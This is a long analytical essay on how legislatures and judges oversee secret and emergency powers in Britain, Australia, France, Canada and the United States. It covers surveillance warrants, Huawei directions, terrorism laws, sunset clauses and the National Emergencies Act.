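The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 replaced section 94 with warrants for bulk communications data and national security notices. A notice can require a telecoms company to take specified steps, including steps to deal with an emergency. Under the "double lock", a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must approve a warrant or notice before it takes effect. A bulk warrant lapses after six months unless the minister renews it and a judge approves the renewal.

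For some other warrants, the minister can act first in an urgent case. The judge must then decide by the end of the third working day, and the warrant ends if the judge refuses. The draft bill had allowed five days. This is after-the-fact review, but with a short deadline and a default that works against the minister.

The judges have provided a check that Parliament did not. Under section 94, nobody outside the government had to approve an order or even read it, but now somebody independent reads each one. It is difficult to know how hard the judges push back. Public bodies obtained just under 360,000 authorisations in 2023 across all surveillance powers, and the judges refused few of the applications that came to them, according to *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report* (2025), from the office that employs the judges and their inspectors. Most of those authorisations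 had nothing to do with ministers. The low number of refusals could mean that the applications were careful or that the judges were deferential. The Act tells judges to apply the principles of judicial review, which some critics thought too weak because a court applying them does not simply substitute its own view.

The judges still depend on what the agencies tell them. In 2019 MI5 disclosed that it had been storing some intercepted material in breach of the Act's safeguards. The tribunal ruled in 2023 that MI5 had done so for years, while the warrants continued. In July 2026 the Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, reported on false evidence MI5 had given to courts about an informant known as Agent X. He called the findings "extremely serious", and IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* records that MI5 should have checked its facts more carefully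 before informing his office.

Parliament now receives a yearly report from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner. The prime minister can leave out passages on security grounds, but only after consulting the Commissioner. In IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2024*, the Commissioner, Brian Leveson, told the prime minister that he did not need to send a separate secret letter for that year because he could cover everything in the published report.

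### The Huawei directions

Parliament took a different approach when it gave ministers power over telecoms equipment. Under the *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021*, the law behind the Huawei restrictions, a minister can direct network operators to limit or remove a designated supplier's products. No judge approves the direction. The minister must lay it before Parliament, unless that would be contrary to national security. This is close to the 1984 model. Labour MPs proposed that the Intelligence and Security Committee should receive whatever ministers withheld, but the government did not agree.

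The first use of the power was nevertheless public. In October 2022 the government designated Huawei, gave directions to 35 operators and published the documents, which set a deadline of the end of 2027 for removing Huawei equipment from 5G networks. Because the deadlines were public, journalists could report in January 2024 that BT had missed an earlier deadline for the most sensitive part of its network.

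Ministers had little reason to hide these orders. They had announced the ban in July 2020, more than a year before the Act passed, and consulted Huawei and the operators before issuing the orders. The case shows that ministers will publish a direction when the policy is already public and they want credit for it. It is much weaker evidence of what they would do with an order they found embarrassing, and the public would not know if they had withheld any others.

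### Takeovers and the argument over who may see the files

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block, undo or attach conditions to a takeover. These orders are all based on national security, but ministers must publish a notice of each final order, though they can leave out sensitive details. They must also send Parliament a yearly report with figures, and they cannot withhold the basic counts on security grounds.

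| Year to March | Takeovers notified | Called in for full review | Final orders | Blocked or undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 866 | 65 | 15 | 5 |
| 2024 | 906 | 41 | 5 | 0 |
| 2025 | 1,143 | 56 | 17 | 1 |

An MP can see from these figures that ministers rarely intervene and that full reviews became less common after the first year, but not whether any decision was right. The fall from 15 orders to 5 could reflect fewer risky deals, better advice to buyers or a softer line on China, and an MP would need the case files to know which.

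Parliament argued about those files before the Act passed. In April 2021 the Lords voted to require ministers to send the Intelligence and Security Committee any details they kept out of the public report. Supporters said the Commons business committee, which would otherwise scrutinise those details, had neither the clearances nor the secure offices to handle top secret material. The government replied that the business committee was the natural body because the business department would take the decisions. The Commons removed the amendment and the Lords accepted the change.

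The government later agreed terms for showing the business committee some sensitive material. In February 2023 it moved the unit that examines takeovers to the Cabinet Office, so the committee no longer shadowed the department in charge, which had been the government's reason for choosing it. Ministers can change an informal agreement more easily than a law, and a reorganisation may remove their reasons for choosing a particular committee.

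### Australia's power to step in

Australia has gone further than Britain. Part 3A of its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, added in 2021, lets the government take over the response to a serious cyber incident at a company that runs essential infrastructure, including some data centres. Officials can demand information or order the company to act. As a last resort, the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to GCHQ, can enter the company's systems, change data and disconnect computers.

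The conditions are strict. The Home Affairs minister must be satisfied of all of the following:

- An incident has happened, is happening or is about to happen, and affects critical infrastructure.
- There is a material risk of serious harm to Australia's stability, defence or national security.
- No existing regulatory system could deal with it effectively.

Before ordering action, the minister must also find that the company is unwilling or unable to respond properly and that the order is proportionate and technically feasible. The prime minister and the defence minister must also agree to any direct intervention. An authorisation lasts at most 20 days, but the minister can give another.

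The law requires disclosure regardless of the minister's opinion. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, an independent official who supervises the agencies, receives a copy of the authorisation. After the incident, the department must give parliament's joint intelligence committee a written report describing each direction, but the public sees only a yearly count.

Those yearly reports recorded no use of the power in its first years. The conditions may have restrained ministers, but Australia may also not have had a bad enough incident, or companies may have cooperated because they knew the power existed. Ministers may also have agreed with Microsoft, which had warned that officials who did not know a company's network could make an attack worse.

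The best test came in late 2022, when criminals stole the personal data of millions of customers from the telecoms company Optus and the health insurer Medibank. The government did not use Part 3A. Clare O'Neil, then the responsible minister, later called the law "bloody useless" in such a case, because it could help stop an attack but not deal with its consequences. The law's limits therefore constrained her, and the government responded by changing them. In 2024 parliament extended Part 3A to cover the aftermath of an incident and emergencies other than cyber-attacks.

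### When every order is about national security

In most laws, a national security exception lets ministers leave out a small part of what they would otherwise have to report. Hardly anything in the Coronavirus Act reports, for example, could have endangered the country. But if ministers can use a law only for national security, the same exception can cover every order. The five laws differ mainly in who must see an order when the public cannot.

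| Law | What Parliament as a whole receives | Who else must see the order | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 94 | A copy, unless the minister withholds it | Nobody | It continues |
| Investigatory Powers Act, bulk data | The Commissioner's yearly report | A judge, beforehand | It lapses after six months |
| Telecommunications (Security) Act | A copy, unless the minister withholds it | Nobody | It continues |
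| National Security and Investment Act | A notice of each final order and yearly figures | Nobody, though a committee may by agreement | It continues |
| Australia's Part 3A | A yearly count | The Inspector-General and the intelligence committee | It lapses within 20 days |

The British government replies that the exception depends on the harm from disclosure, not on the reason for the order, and that many directions can still be published. This reading of the law is correct, and the Huawei directions and the takeover notices are examples of orders that were published. But both followed weeks or months of consultation with companies that already knew what was coming. An order to cut off an AI model during an attack would be different, because naming the model might help the attackers.

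That danger may pass within weeks, once engineers have repaired the weakness. Section 94 did not require ministers to reconsider whether a direction still needed to be secret. GCHQ considered that question every six months from 2014, and the directions stayed secret after each review until November 2015. Setting a fixed date for review would help only if the decision were made by someone other than the minister or the agency that requested the direction.

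If ministers keep Narayan's promise that someone in Parliament will see redacted clause 43 directions, and choose the Intelligence and Security Committee, the committee will need more staff. It published two inquiry reports and one annual report between July 2023 and March 2025, a period that included a general election, according to its *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025). In the notice, the committee complained of the "long-standing inadequacy" of its resources and remit, but welcomed the first signs that the government would address them.

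## Do emergency powers become permanent?

The secret directions to telecoms companies stayed in force for years partly because nobody had to renew them. When legislators grant an emergency power openly, they usually ask for an end date, and ministers often agree, but the power may still outlast that date.

Normalisation is the process by which measures that a government adopted as temporary and exceptional become routine or permanent. An end date does not rule it out. Parliament brought back income tax in 1842 as a three-year measure, and the tax still expires every April unless MPs renew it, but nobody now thinks of it as temporary. Emergency powers can go the same way through at least four mechanisms:

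- Renewal becomes a routine vote. Legislators keep extending the power because none of them wants to have ended it the week before an attack. American presidents still renew an emergency that Jimmy Carter declared in 1979.
- Temporary measures move into ordinary law. The government ends the emergency but re-enacts its powers without an end date.
- Each measure becomes the baseline for the next. People compare a new proposal with the last emergency law, not with the law before the emergency, so it looks like a small step.
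- Agencies come to depend on the power. Police and prosecutors build their methods around it, and can then truthfully warn that losing it would be disruptive.

An emergency power can also last because the threat lasts, and a legislature that keeps it for that reason has not failed. Oversight should be judged by whether anyone able to end the power seriously considers doing so.

### Britain's temporary terrorism law, 1974 to 2000

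On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in two days, 28 and 29 November (Hansard index, *Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Bill*). The Act let ministers ban organisations and let the police hold suspects for up to seven days without charge. Ministers could also make "exclusion orders", which barred people, including British citizens, from part of the United Kingdom.

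The Prevention of Terrorism Act was to last six months. Parliament replaced it in 1976, 1984 and 1989 and renewed it in between. The 1984 version had a fixed five-year limit, but the government then decided that its successor should have no final date, only a yearly vote, according to Hansard's *Prevention of Terrorism*. In 1995 the Home Secretary, Michael Howard, told MPs that his predecessors had all hoped to give up the powers, but for most of the past 20 years had not expected to. He also reminded them that the IRA had fired mortar bombs at Heathrow airport during the previous year's renewal debate (Hansard, 1995).

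The Labour Party opposed renewal in these votes from 1983 to 1995, but the Act continued because the government always had a majority. The government won by 217 to 129 in 1983, according to Hansard's *Prevention and Suppression of Terrorism* (1983), and by 303 to 138 in 1991, according to Statewatch's *PTA debate [1991]* (1991).

Some of the powers did change, most clearly exclusion orders. Labour had objected to them for years and stopped using them after it won the 1997 election. It left them out of the 1998 renewal order, which it could do because the Act allowed renewal in part, unlike the all-or-nothing motions under the Coronavirus Act. In the 1999 debate, the Home Secretary, Jack Straw, said that the orders were wrong in principle and had been of limited use (Hansard 1999). The policy changed because the government had changed, and the yearly vote only gave the new government a convenient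 way to make the change.

A court ruling led, very slowly, to the other main change. In November 1988 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Brogan* that the police had held suspects too long without taking them before a judge. The government kept the power and derogated from the European Convention on Human Rights, meaning that it formally suspended the right in question on the grounds of an emergency. Judges did not get to decide on longer detention until the Terrorism Act 2000.

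The yearly reports had less effect. John Rowe QC, who reviewed the Act for the government, found that the police had used their powers properly in 1998 and recommended renewal. He also doubted that some provisions Parliament had rushed through after the Omagh bombing that August were compatible with the right to a fair trial. Straw disagreed and asked MPs to renew those provisions.

Straw also told MPs that he hoped this would be one of the last renewal debates, because permanent legislation was coming. The Terrorism Act 2000 made the main powers permanent and replaced the annual vote with an annual report, according to the explanatory notes to the Home Office's *Terrorism Act 2000* (2000). It also extended the law from terrorism connected with Northern Ireland and some international terrorism to terrorism of every kind. This was two years after the Good Friday Agreement had largely ended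 the conflict that gave rise to the powers.

The government had a decent case for what it did. After 26 years the word "temporary" was misleading, and the bill followed a judge's inquiry and a public consultation rather than a week of shock. It also gave banned organisations a right of appeal. Moving a power into ordinary law can therefore improve its safeguards, but in this case it also meant that ministers no longer had to ask the legislature to renew the power.

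### Detention without trial and the Newton Committee

The next emergency came little more than a year after Parliament passed the permanent law. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Part 4 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 let the Home Secretary detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial if he could not deport them. Britain had to derogate from the Convention again.

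Ministers offered Parliament several safeguards in return, including regular renewal votes on Part 4. Four peers spoke in the 2003 Lords debate on renewing it, including the minister who proposed the motion, according to the University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses*.

A better safeguard was a committee of Privy Counsellors (senior politicians and others who could see secret material), chaired by the former Conservative minister Lord Newton. The Act gave the committee the unusual power to name provisions in its report that would lapse after six months unless both Houses debated the report, and the committee named the whole Act.

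The committee published its report on 18 December 2003. It wanted ministers to replace indefinite detention "as a matter of urgency" with measures that did not require a derogation (quoted in Amnesty International's *UK Anti-Terrorism Laws*). David Blunkett, then Home Secretary, replied that he would be failing in his duty to protect the public if he gave up the powers, according to Statewatch's *Committee of senior parliamentarians calls for Britain's Guantanamo Bay to be scrapped*.

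The government published its formal response on the day of the Commons debate, 25 February 2004. Lord Lester later asked why ministers had rejected most of the recommendations before both Houses had debated them, and the minister's answer did not really explain it (Hansard, 2004). The Lords debated the report on 4 March, on a motion to take note of it. That met the Act's condition, and the powers continued. The committee could force a debate by a deadline, but ministers did not have to persuade either House or win a vote.

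On 16 December 2004 the Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled by eight to one that the detention power breached the Convention. They found it disproportionate, and discriminatory because it applied only to foreigners even though some British suspects posed the same kind of threat. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so the ruling did not free anyone. But Part 4 was due to expire in March 2005 unless Parliament renewed it, and ministers replaced it rather than ask MPs to extend a power that the country's most senior judges had just condemned.

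A court ruling led to the change, and the expiry date determined its timing. The Newton Committee's report may have mattered more than its reception in Parliament suggests. Ministers could dismiss it in February, but in December Lord Bingham drew on its findings in the leading judgment, and ministers could not outvote the court.

### Control orders and what followed

The replacement, the Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005, created control orders, which let the Home Secretary, without a trial, impose long curfews on suspects and restrict where they went and whom they met. The Law Lords had objected to singling out foreigners, so the new law covered British citizens as well.

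Parliament had to renew the control order powers every year, and 13 MPs attended the first renewal debate, in 2006. The courts were more demanding. The Law Lords ruled in 2007 that an 18-hour curfew was an unlawful deprivation of liberty, and in 2009 that suspects must learn enough of the case against them to answer it. The coalition government that took office in 2010 replaced control orders with milder Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures (TPIMs), which could last two years at most and did not let ministers make suspects move to another town.

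Parliament later tightened the milder version. It restored forced relocation in 2015, after two suspects absconded, and raised the maximum length of a TPIM to five years in 2021. In 2016 it also had to decide whether to keep TPIMs at all, because the powers in the 2011 Act would expire after five years unless renewed. A Commons committee discussed this for 32 minutes, and one member, Richard Arkless of the Scottish National Party, complained that he had expected to hear how well the measures had worked and had not. PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (2016) notes that the full House then approved the renewal on 31 October without debate.

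The limit on holding terrorism suspects before charge rose and then partly fell. Parliament doubled it from seven days to 14 in 2003, then raised it to 28 in 2006 after MPs rejected the government's request for 90. The 28-day limit had to be renewed each year or it would drop back to 14. In the 2009 debate, the Conservative peer Baroness Neville-Jones said she could not support a change after a debate so "short and incomplete". By January 2011 she was the security minister, and the government let the limit fall to 14 days. The police had not held anyone for longer than that since 2007, which made the power easier to give up. Even so, 14 days is twice the limit that was controversial in the 1980s.

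### Northern Ireland's trials without juries

Parliament has kept a stricter form of the yearly-vote model for trials without juries in Northern Ireland. These trials began in 1973, when paramilitary groups on both sides could threaten jurors. A judge sitting alone tried every case involving certain listed offences. The Justice and Security (Northern Ireland) Act 2007 made jury trials the norm but let the Director of Public Prosecutions certify individual cases for trial by a judge alone.

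The provisions last two years at a time. To extend them, ministers must get both Houses to approve a draft order, so the provisions lapse if Parliament does nothing. Both Houses have approved all nine extensions, the latest of which runs until 31 July 2027. The law does not limit how many times the provisions can be extended.

In June 2025, all the parties that spoke in the Commons committee supported a ninth extension of the provisions for non-jury trials in Northern Ireland (Hansard, *Draft Justice and Security (Northern Ireland) Act 2007*, 2025). The Liberal Democrats hoped it would be the last, and ministers had hoped the same of the 2021 extension (Irish Legal News, *Non-jury courts set to continue in Northern Ireland*). In the 2025 debate, the minister, Fleur Anderson, said officials would spend the next two years examining how to move away from the provisions. In December 2025, the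 Ulster Unionist MP Robin Swann asked whether that was still the plan, and the Justice Secretary, David Lammy, offered him a meeting (Parallel Parliament, *Criminal Court Reform Debate*, 2025).

The power is now rarely used. Judges sat without a jury in 10 of 1,501 Crown Court cases in 2024, and the Director of Public Prosecutions granted 17 requests for non-jury trial certificates that year and refused five. Supporters argue that paramilitaries still control some neighbourhoods, and that the ordinary law on jury tampering requires proof to a criminal standard, which may come too late to protect the juror.

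Seventeen people and organisations, including the police, MI5 and the prosecution service, answered the government's consultation before the 2025 extension. Nine were in favour and three against. The objectors, whose points the Northern Ireland Office's *Non-Jury Trials* (2025) summarises, thought that officials now treated these trials as normal, and that each renewal drew few responses and the same arguments. Some also argued that if the riskiest cases never go before a jury, nobody can find out whether paramilitaries would still threaten the jurors. Judges reported no intimidation of jurors or witnesses in the previous two years, but supporters can credit the provisions for that, while opponents can argue that it shows they are no longer needed.

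Independent reviewers have had some influence on how the non-jury trial system runs, but less on whether it continues. They have reported every year since 2018, and the minister credited them with speeding up decisions. One reviewer asked the government to consider a final expiry date, to give the agencies time to prepare, but the government has not set one. Jonathan Hall KC, the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, refused to support another extension unless ministers dealt with delay. In his *Response to Non-Jury Trials Consultation* (2024), he described a trial in which 17 months passed between the end of the prosecution's case and the verdict, and argued that no court would have kept a jury waiting so long. Parliament approved the extension about six months later.

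The Irish Republic's juryless Special Criminal Court depends on emergency-era Acts that parliament keeps renewing, and the government now plans to repeal them and set up a permanent non-jury court, according to Irish Legal News' *Special Criminal Court to be replaced with new permanent non-jury court*.

### France, 2015 to 2017

France is a better test of parliamentary monitoring because its legislators had far more information than British MPs usually get. Within hours of the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015, which killed 130 people, the president declared a state of emergency under a 1955 law from the Algerian war. Without a judge's approval, the interior minister could then put people under house arrest, and prefects, the government's local representatives, could order house searches.

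In France, a declared state of emergency lasts 12 days, and only Parliament can extend it, by passing a law with a new end date. Parliament extended the 2015 emergency six times, and it ended on 1 November 2017, almost two years after it began (Hennette-Vauchez 2018, *La France sous état d'urgence*). On 14 July 2016, President Hollande had announced that he would let it expire that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice, killing 86 people, and within a week Parliament extended the emergency again.

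The first extension law required the government to inform both chambers of its measures without delay and entitled them to ask for more information. The law committees of both chambers took on the powers of a formal inquiry. Dominique Raimbourg, who led the monitoring in the lower house, told Revue Politique et Parlementaire that his committee had heard the main officials under oath and regularly published figures online. The committee worked from copies of the orders sent by the interior ministry, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Bilan statistique de l'état d'urgence* (2017).

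According to a report by the Assemblée nationale, officials carried out 3,320 searches and ordered 358 house arrests in the first three months of France's state of emergency. The searches led to 394 arrests, about one for every eight searches, and the seizure of 560 weapons. On 30 June 2017, 62 people were under house arrest.

The monitors did affect the terms of the emergency. In December 2016 the government proposed to cap house arrest at 15 months unless new facts emerged. The committee prepared a different text that took account of *Rapport d'information sur le contrôle parlementaire de l'état d'urgence* (Raimbourg and Poisson, 2016), the advice of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and the situation of about 40 people still confined. The resulting law set the limit at 12 months, with extensions possible. This is unusually good evidence that scrutiny after the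 fact restrained a government, because it tightened the limit on a power that ministers were using and wanted to keep. However, the court's advice pointed the same way, so the change was not due to the monitors alone.

Raimbourg and Poisson had no such success with the length of the emergency. They, the Conseil d'État and the Constitutional Council all warned that it should not go on indefinitely, but Parliament extended it anyway.

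The French government ended its state of emergency only after moving several emergency powers into ordinary law. Gauvain (2017) presented this as a controlled exit in the committee report *renforçant la sécurité intérieure et la lutte contre le terrorisme*. The law of 30 October 2017 let prefects set up security zones, close places of worship and, with a judge's permission, search suspects' homes. It also let the interior minister require suspects to stay within their town. These powers were milder than the emergency versions, which had allowed searches without a judge's permission and confinement at home for part of the day. Legislators set the four measures to expire at the end of 2020, then extended them, and made them permanent in July 2021.

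The think tank Terra Nova (2018) praised the lower house's monitoring and wanted more of it, arguing that the public should not have to rely on official figures on how many attacks were prevented. But good monitoring may also make it easier to normalise emergency powers, because legislators who have watched a power closely for two years and seen its worst features removed may feel more comfortable keeping the rest.

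### Do emergencies damage democracies?

Much of this debate stems from the fear that emergency rule weakens democracy as a whole. Lührmann and Rooney (2020) tested this in *Autocratization by Decree* with data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency.

*Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019) explains how the researchers measured erosion. They used data from the Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem) in Sweden, which combines the judgments of more than 3,000 country experts. They found 54 episodes in the data in which a democracy declined substantially or broke down. They matched these with two lists of declared emergencies and controlled for other influences, such as economic development and inequality.

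The 75% is a relative increase in a small risk. Sixty countries over 43 years make at most 2,580 country-years of democracy, so 54 episodes come to roughly two per hundred country-years, or somewhat more because not all the countries were democratic throughout. If the yearly risk without an emergency were 2%, a 75% increase would raise it to 3.5%. The estimate has also varied between editions. *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), an earlier edition, put it at 59%.

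The direction of cause is harder to establish. A leader who already means to weaken the courts and the press has a reason to declare an emergency, and a country sliding into conflict tends to have more emergencies and a weaker democracy. Figures for national income and inequality capture neither the leader's intentions nor the slide into conflict. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledged this difficulty in their earlier edition, where they compared emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of illness and also make it worse.

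In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz studied established democracies between 1973 and 2018 and found that emergencies declared over domestic, man-made events were associated with democratic decline, while those declared after natural disasters were not. If the legal powers alone caused the decline, some of it should also appear after natural disasters. It seems more likely that emergency powers are dangerous mainly where leaders have political opponents to use them against. Peltz also found abuse less likely where the high court was independent and where opposition parties could investigate the government.

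The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* reached a similar view from case studies of South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey. Emergencies in these countries sped up a democratic decline that leaders had often already begun. Because the researchers chose countries where democracy had declined, the study cannot show how often emergencies do harm, and they note that many democracies survive emergencies intact.

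Britain and France are among the countries that kept many emergency powers and remained democracies. Normalising those powers has mostly meant that suspects there gradually lost protections, a change that would hardly show up in an index of national democracy.

### When powers do end

Powers do sometimes end, and the reasons vary a good deal.

| Power | What ended it | What came next |
|---|---|---|
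| US Sedition Act, 1798 | Its end date in 1801, as the presidency changed hands | The new president pardoned those convicted |
| British exclusion orders | A new government after 1997 | Parliament left them out of the 2000 Act |
| Indefinite detention, UK | A court ruling shortly before a renewal date | Control orders |
| 28-day detention, UK | A new government let it lapse in 2011 | The limit stayed at 14 days |
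| Preventive arrest, Canada | MPs voted against renewal in 2007 | A later parliament restored it in 2013 |
| Detention for questioning, Australia | Repeal in 2020 | The power to question people continued |

In three of these cases the government had just changed. The Sedition Act, which made it a crime to publish certain criticisms of the government, expired on the last day of John Adams's presidency, according to Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament a brief history of sunset clauses*. The Canadian case is the only one in which legislators ended a power against the government's wishes, by a vote of 159 to 124, which they could do because the government had no majority. The power returned under a majority government. With the temporary parts of the Coronavirus Act, by contrast, ministers mostly gave up powers they no longer needed.

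Researchers disagree about whether sunset clauses help. Supporters of the clauses expect legislators to think more clearly once the panic has passed. Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, argues that Congress should have put end dates on its 2001 and 2002 authorisations of military force, and that regular renewal would almost certainly have produced a narrower counterterrorism law. Successive presidents did stretch the 2001 law to cover groups that did not exist when Congress passed it. But we can only guess what Congress would have done at a renewal date, and the British record suggests it might simply have renewed the law.

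Sceptics argue that sunset clauses help bad laws to pass. McGarrity, Gulati and Williams (2013), in *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws*, describe the criticism that an end date is the "spoonful of sugar" that gets such a law through Parliament. Australia's law on questioning and detention by ASIO, its domestic security agency, is an example. According to AUSPUBLAW's *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (2016), the opposition agreed to it in 2003 only because it would expire after three years, following a committee review. Parliament kept extending it, and the detention power survived for 17 years although ASIO never used it. In 2025 the government introduced a bill to make the questioning power permanent. Each renewal can also give a law more legitimacy, since ministers can say that Parliament has reviewed and approved it again.

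Both sides may be right about different sunset clauses. In *From anti-terrorism legislation to COVID emergency laws*, De Vries and Molloy conclude from anti-terrorism laws that sunset clauses can restore some democratic accountability, but only with a thorough review based on evidence. That fits the British renewals, where members repeatedly complained that they did not know how ministers had used the powers.

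A good review may not be enough to end emergency powers. The Newton Committee produced one, and ministers rejected it. Canada's reviews of its 2001 Act ran from 2004 to 2007 and led to long reports, but Forcese (2008), in *Fixing the deficiencies in parliamentary review of anti-terrorism law*, found that they confirmed how little time and expertise legislators have for such complex laws. In 2007 Canadian MPs ended preventive arrest mainly because the opposition parties together outnumbered the government.

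## Have the United States and Canada done better by giving legislators a vote?

Besides laws on single powers such as preventive arrest, Canada and the United States have general emergency laws under which legislators are supposed to vote on every emergency a government declares. In 50 years Congress has ended one emergency by such a vote, a month before the president planned to end it himself. Canada's Parliament has dealt with only one declaration, and the cabinet revoked it after nine days, while the Senate was still debating it.

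### The votes Congress was supposed to hold

An American president who declares a national emergency gains powers that Congress has written into many other laws. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, counts nearly 100 provisions that require only the declaration.

In the early 1970s a Senate committee began studying how to end an emergency that President Truman had declared in 1950. It discovered that four were still in force, one of them over a banking crisis. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), by Congress's own research staff, traces how this led to the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The Act ended the old emergencies and set rules for new ones:

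- An emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice renewing it.
- Within six months of the declaration, and every six months after that, each House must "meet to consider a vote" on ending it.
- A resolution to end an emergency gets a fast track. A committee has 15 calendar days to report on it, and the full House or Senate should vote within three more.
- The president must report to Congress every six months on what the government spent because of the emergency.

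Romano Mazzoli, a Democratic congressman, told the House that members were "consciously and deliberately forcing ourselves" to face the problem of emergencies at regular intervals, and they did so for about a year. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, chaired by Frank Church, who had helped to write the Act, twice considered the emergency that President Carter had declared over Iran. It told him in 1980 that it saw no need to end it. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of Congress discussing whether to end any emergency between then and 2005.

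Congress now treats its duty to consider every six months whether to end an emergency as optional. Members may propose ending the emergency in each six-month period, but if nobody does, there is no vote. The emergency then continues, and Congress faces no penalty for missing the date.

The yearly expiry has also been a weak check, because the president decides whether to renew. *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a list kept by the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, shows how little the deadline matters. One of the Iran emergencies technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because officials sent the renewal notice late, but the notice continued it anyway. Another, from 1980, seems never to have been renewed or ended.

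Presidents have even used emergencies to get around a law's expiry date. When Congress let the main export control law lapse in August 2001, President George W. Bush declared an emergency to keep the law's regulations in force. Congress did not pass a permanent replacement until 2018. President Trump renewed the emergency again in August 2025.

### Reports about money

The U.S. Code requires the president to send the spending reports within 90 days of the end of each six-month period. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act Expenditure Reports* (2023) explains how to find them and suggests ways to make sure that presidents send them, so the reports probably do not arrive reliably. President Biden delegated some of the reporting to officials in July 2023.

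Even a report filed on time would miss most of what matters, because it covers only government spending. Freezing a foreign company's assets costs the government little, and a tariff brings money in. Britain's two-monthly reports on the Coronavirus Act at least had to mention each power.

### How a 1983 immigration case changed the default

Under the 1976 Act, Congress could end an emergency by a concurrent resolution, which both Houses pass by simple majority and the president does not sign. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not use measures of this kind to overrule the executive, because any measure with legal force had to go to the president, who could veto it.

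Congress amended the Act in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the change, said that if Congress and the president disagreed, they would reach the same impasse either way. That was true after the ruling, but the original Act was designed to avoid an impasse by letting Congress overrule the president.

Now an emergency continues unless two-thirds of those voting in each House override the veto. If every member votes, that takes 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators. A president can therefore keep an emergency going with the support of 34 senators, whereas before 1983 he needed half of one House.

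### What happened when Congress did vote

The threat of a vote may have worked once. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, President Bush used an emergency proclamation to suspend a rule requiring government contractors to pay the usual local wages. On 20 October, George Miller, a Democrat, introduced a resolution to end the proclamation, the first introduced under the Act. Bush revoked the proclamation on 3 November, one day before the committee's 15-day deadline. Some Republicans had also objected to the pay cut, so the deadline was probably not the only reason.

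The first real confrontation came in February 2019, when Congress refused most of the money that Trump wanted for a wall on the Mexican border and he declared an emergency to get it. Both Houses voted twice that year to end the emergency, and Trump vetoed both resolutions. Attempts to override him fell short by 38 votes in the House in March and by seven in the Senate in October.

| Emergency | House vote to end it | Senate vote to end it | Result |
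|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican border, early 2019 | 245–182 | 59–41 | Veto stood |
| Mexican border, September 2019 | 236–174 | 54–41 | Veto stood |
| Covid-19, 2022 | Blocked by a House rule | 48–47, then 62–36 | Emergency continued |
| Covid-19, 2023 | 229–197 | 68–23 | President signed |
| Tariffs on Canada, April 2025 | Blocked by a House rule | 51–48 | Emergency continued |
| Tariffs on Brazil, October 2025 | Blocked by a House rule | 52–48 | Emergency continued |
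| Tariffs on Canada, October 2025 | Blocked by a House rule | 50–46 | Emergency continued |
| Worldwide tariffs, October 2025 | Blocked by a House rule | 51–47 | Emergency continued |
| Tariffs on Canada, February 2026 | 219–211 | None by June 2026 | Emergency continued |

The Covid-19 resolution is the only one that became law. Biden signed it on 10 April 2023, after the White House had announced that the emergency would end on 11 May.

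Vetoes only partly explain why emergencies last. In July 2023 the House debated ending five old ones, over Congo, Libya, Iraq, Yemen and Syria, for 30 minutes each. At most 30 members voted to end any one of them, and at least 381 voted to keep each. These emergencies are the legal basis for sanctions, and ending one could release the assets of people whom few members wanted to help. The House considered the question, as the Act provides, and decided to continue the emergencies.

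### The year without calendar days

Trump's 2025 tariffs were a harder test of the Act. He imposed them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which gives presidents economic powers against foreign threats once they declare an emergency. Presidents had mostly used it for sanctions. On 1 February 2025 he declared an emergency over drugs crossing the Canadian border and used it to justify a 25% tariff on Canadian goods.

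In April, the Senate voted to end that emergency, with four Republicans joining the Democrats (Monicken, Inside Trade). Over three days in late October, it voted against the tariffs on Brazil (*US Senate passes bill to terminate Trump tariffs against Brazil*), then those on Canada (CBS News, *Senate approves Democratic resolution to block Trump's tariffs on Canada*), and then the global tariffs (E&E News, *Senate rejects Trump's global tariffs*).

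None of these resolutions could get through the House, because its Republican majority had blocked members from forcing a vote. The Act lets members force a resolution to the floor once a committee has had it for 15 calendar days. In March 2025, the House adopted a procedural rule for debating a spending bill, which also provided that each remaining day of the session "shall not constitute a calendar day" for resolutions about the 1 February emergency, so the 15 days could never pass.

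The House could do this because the Constitution lets each chamber set its own rules, and a majority can override a procedure that an earlier Congress wrote into law. Democrats had done something similar in 2019, when they switched off the fast track for later resolutions on the border emergency while arranging their own vote on it. They switched it off again in 2021 to protect Biden's Covid-19 emergency. When Paul Gosar, a Republican, responded with an identical resolution under a new number, they passed a second rule to cover it too.

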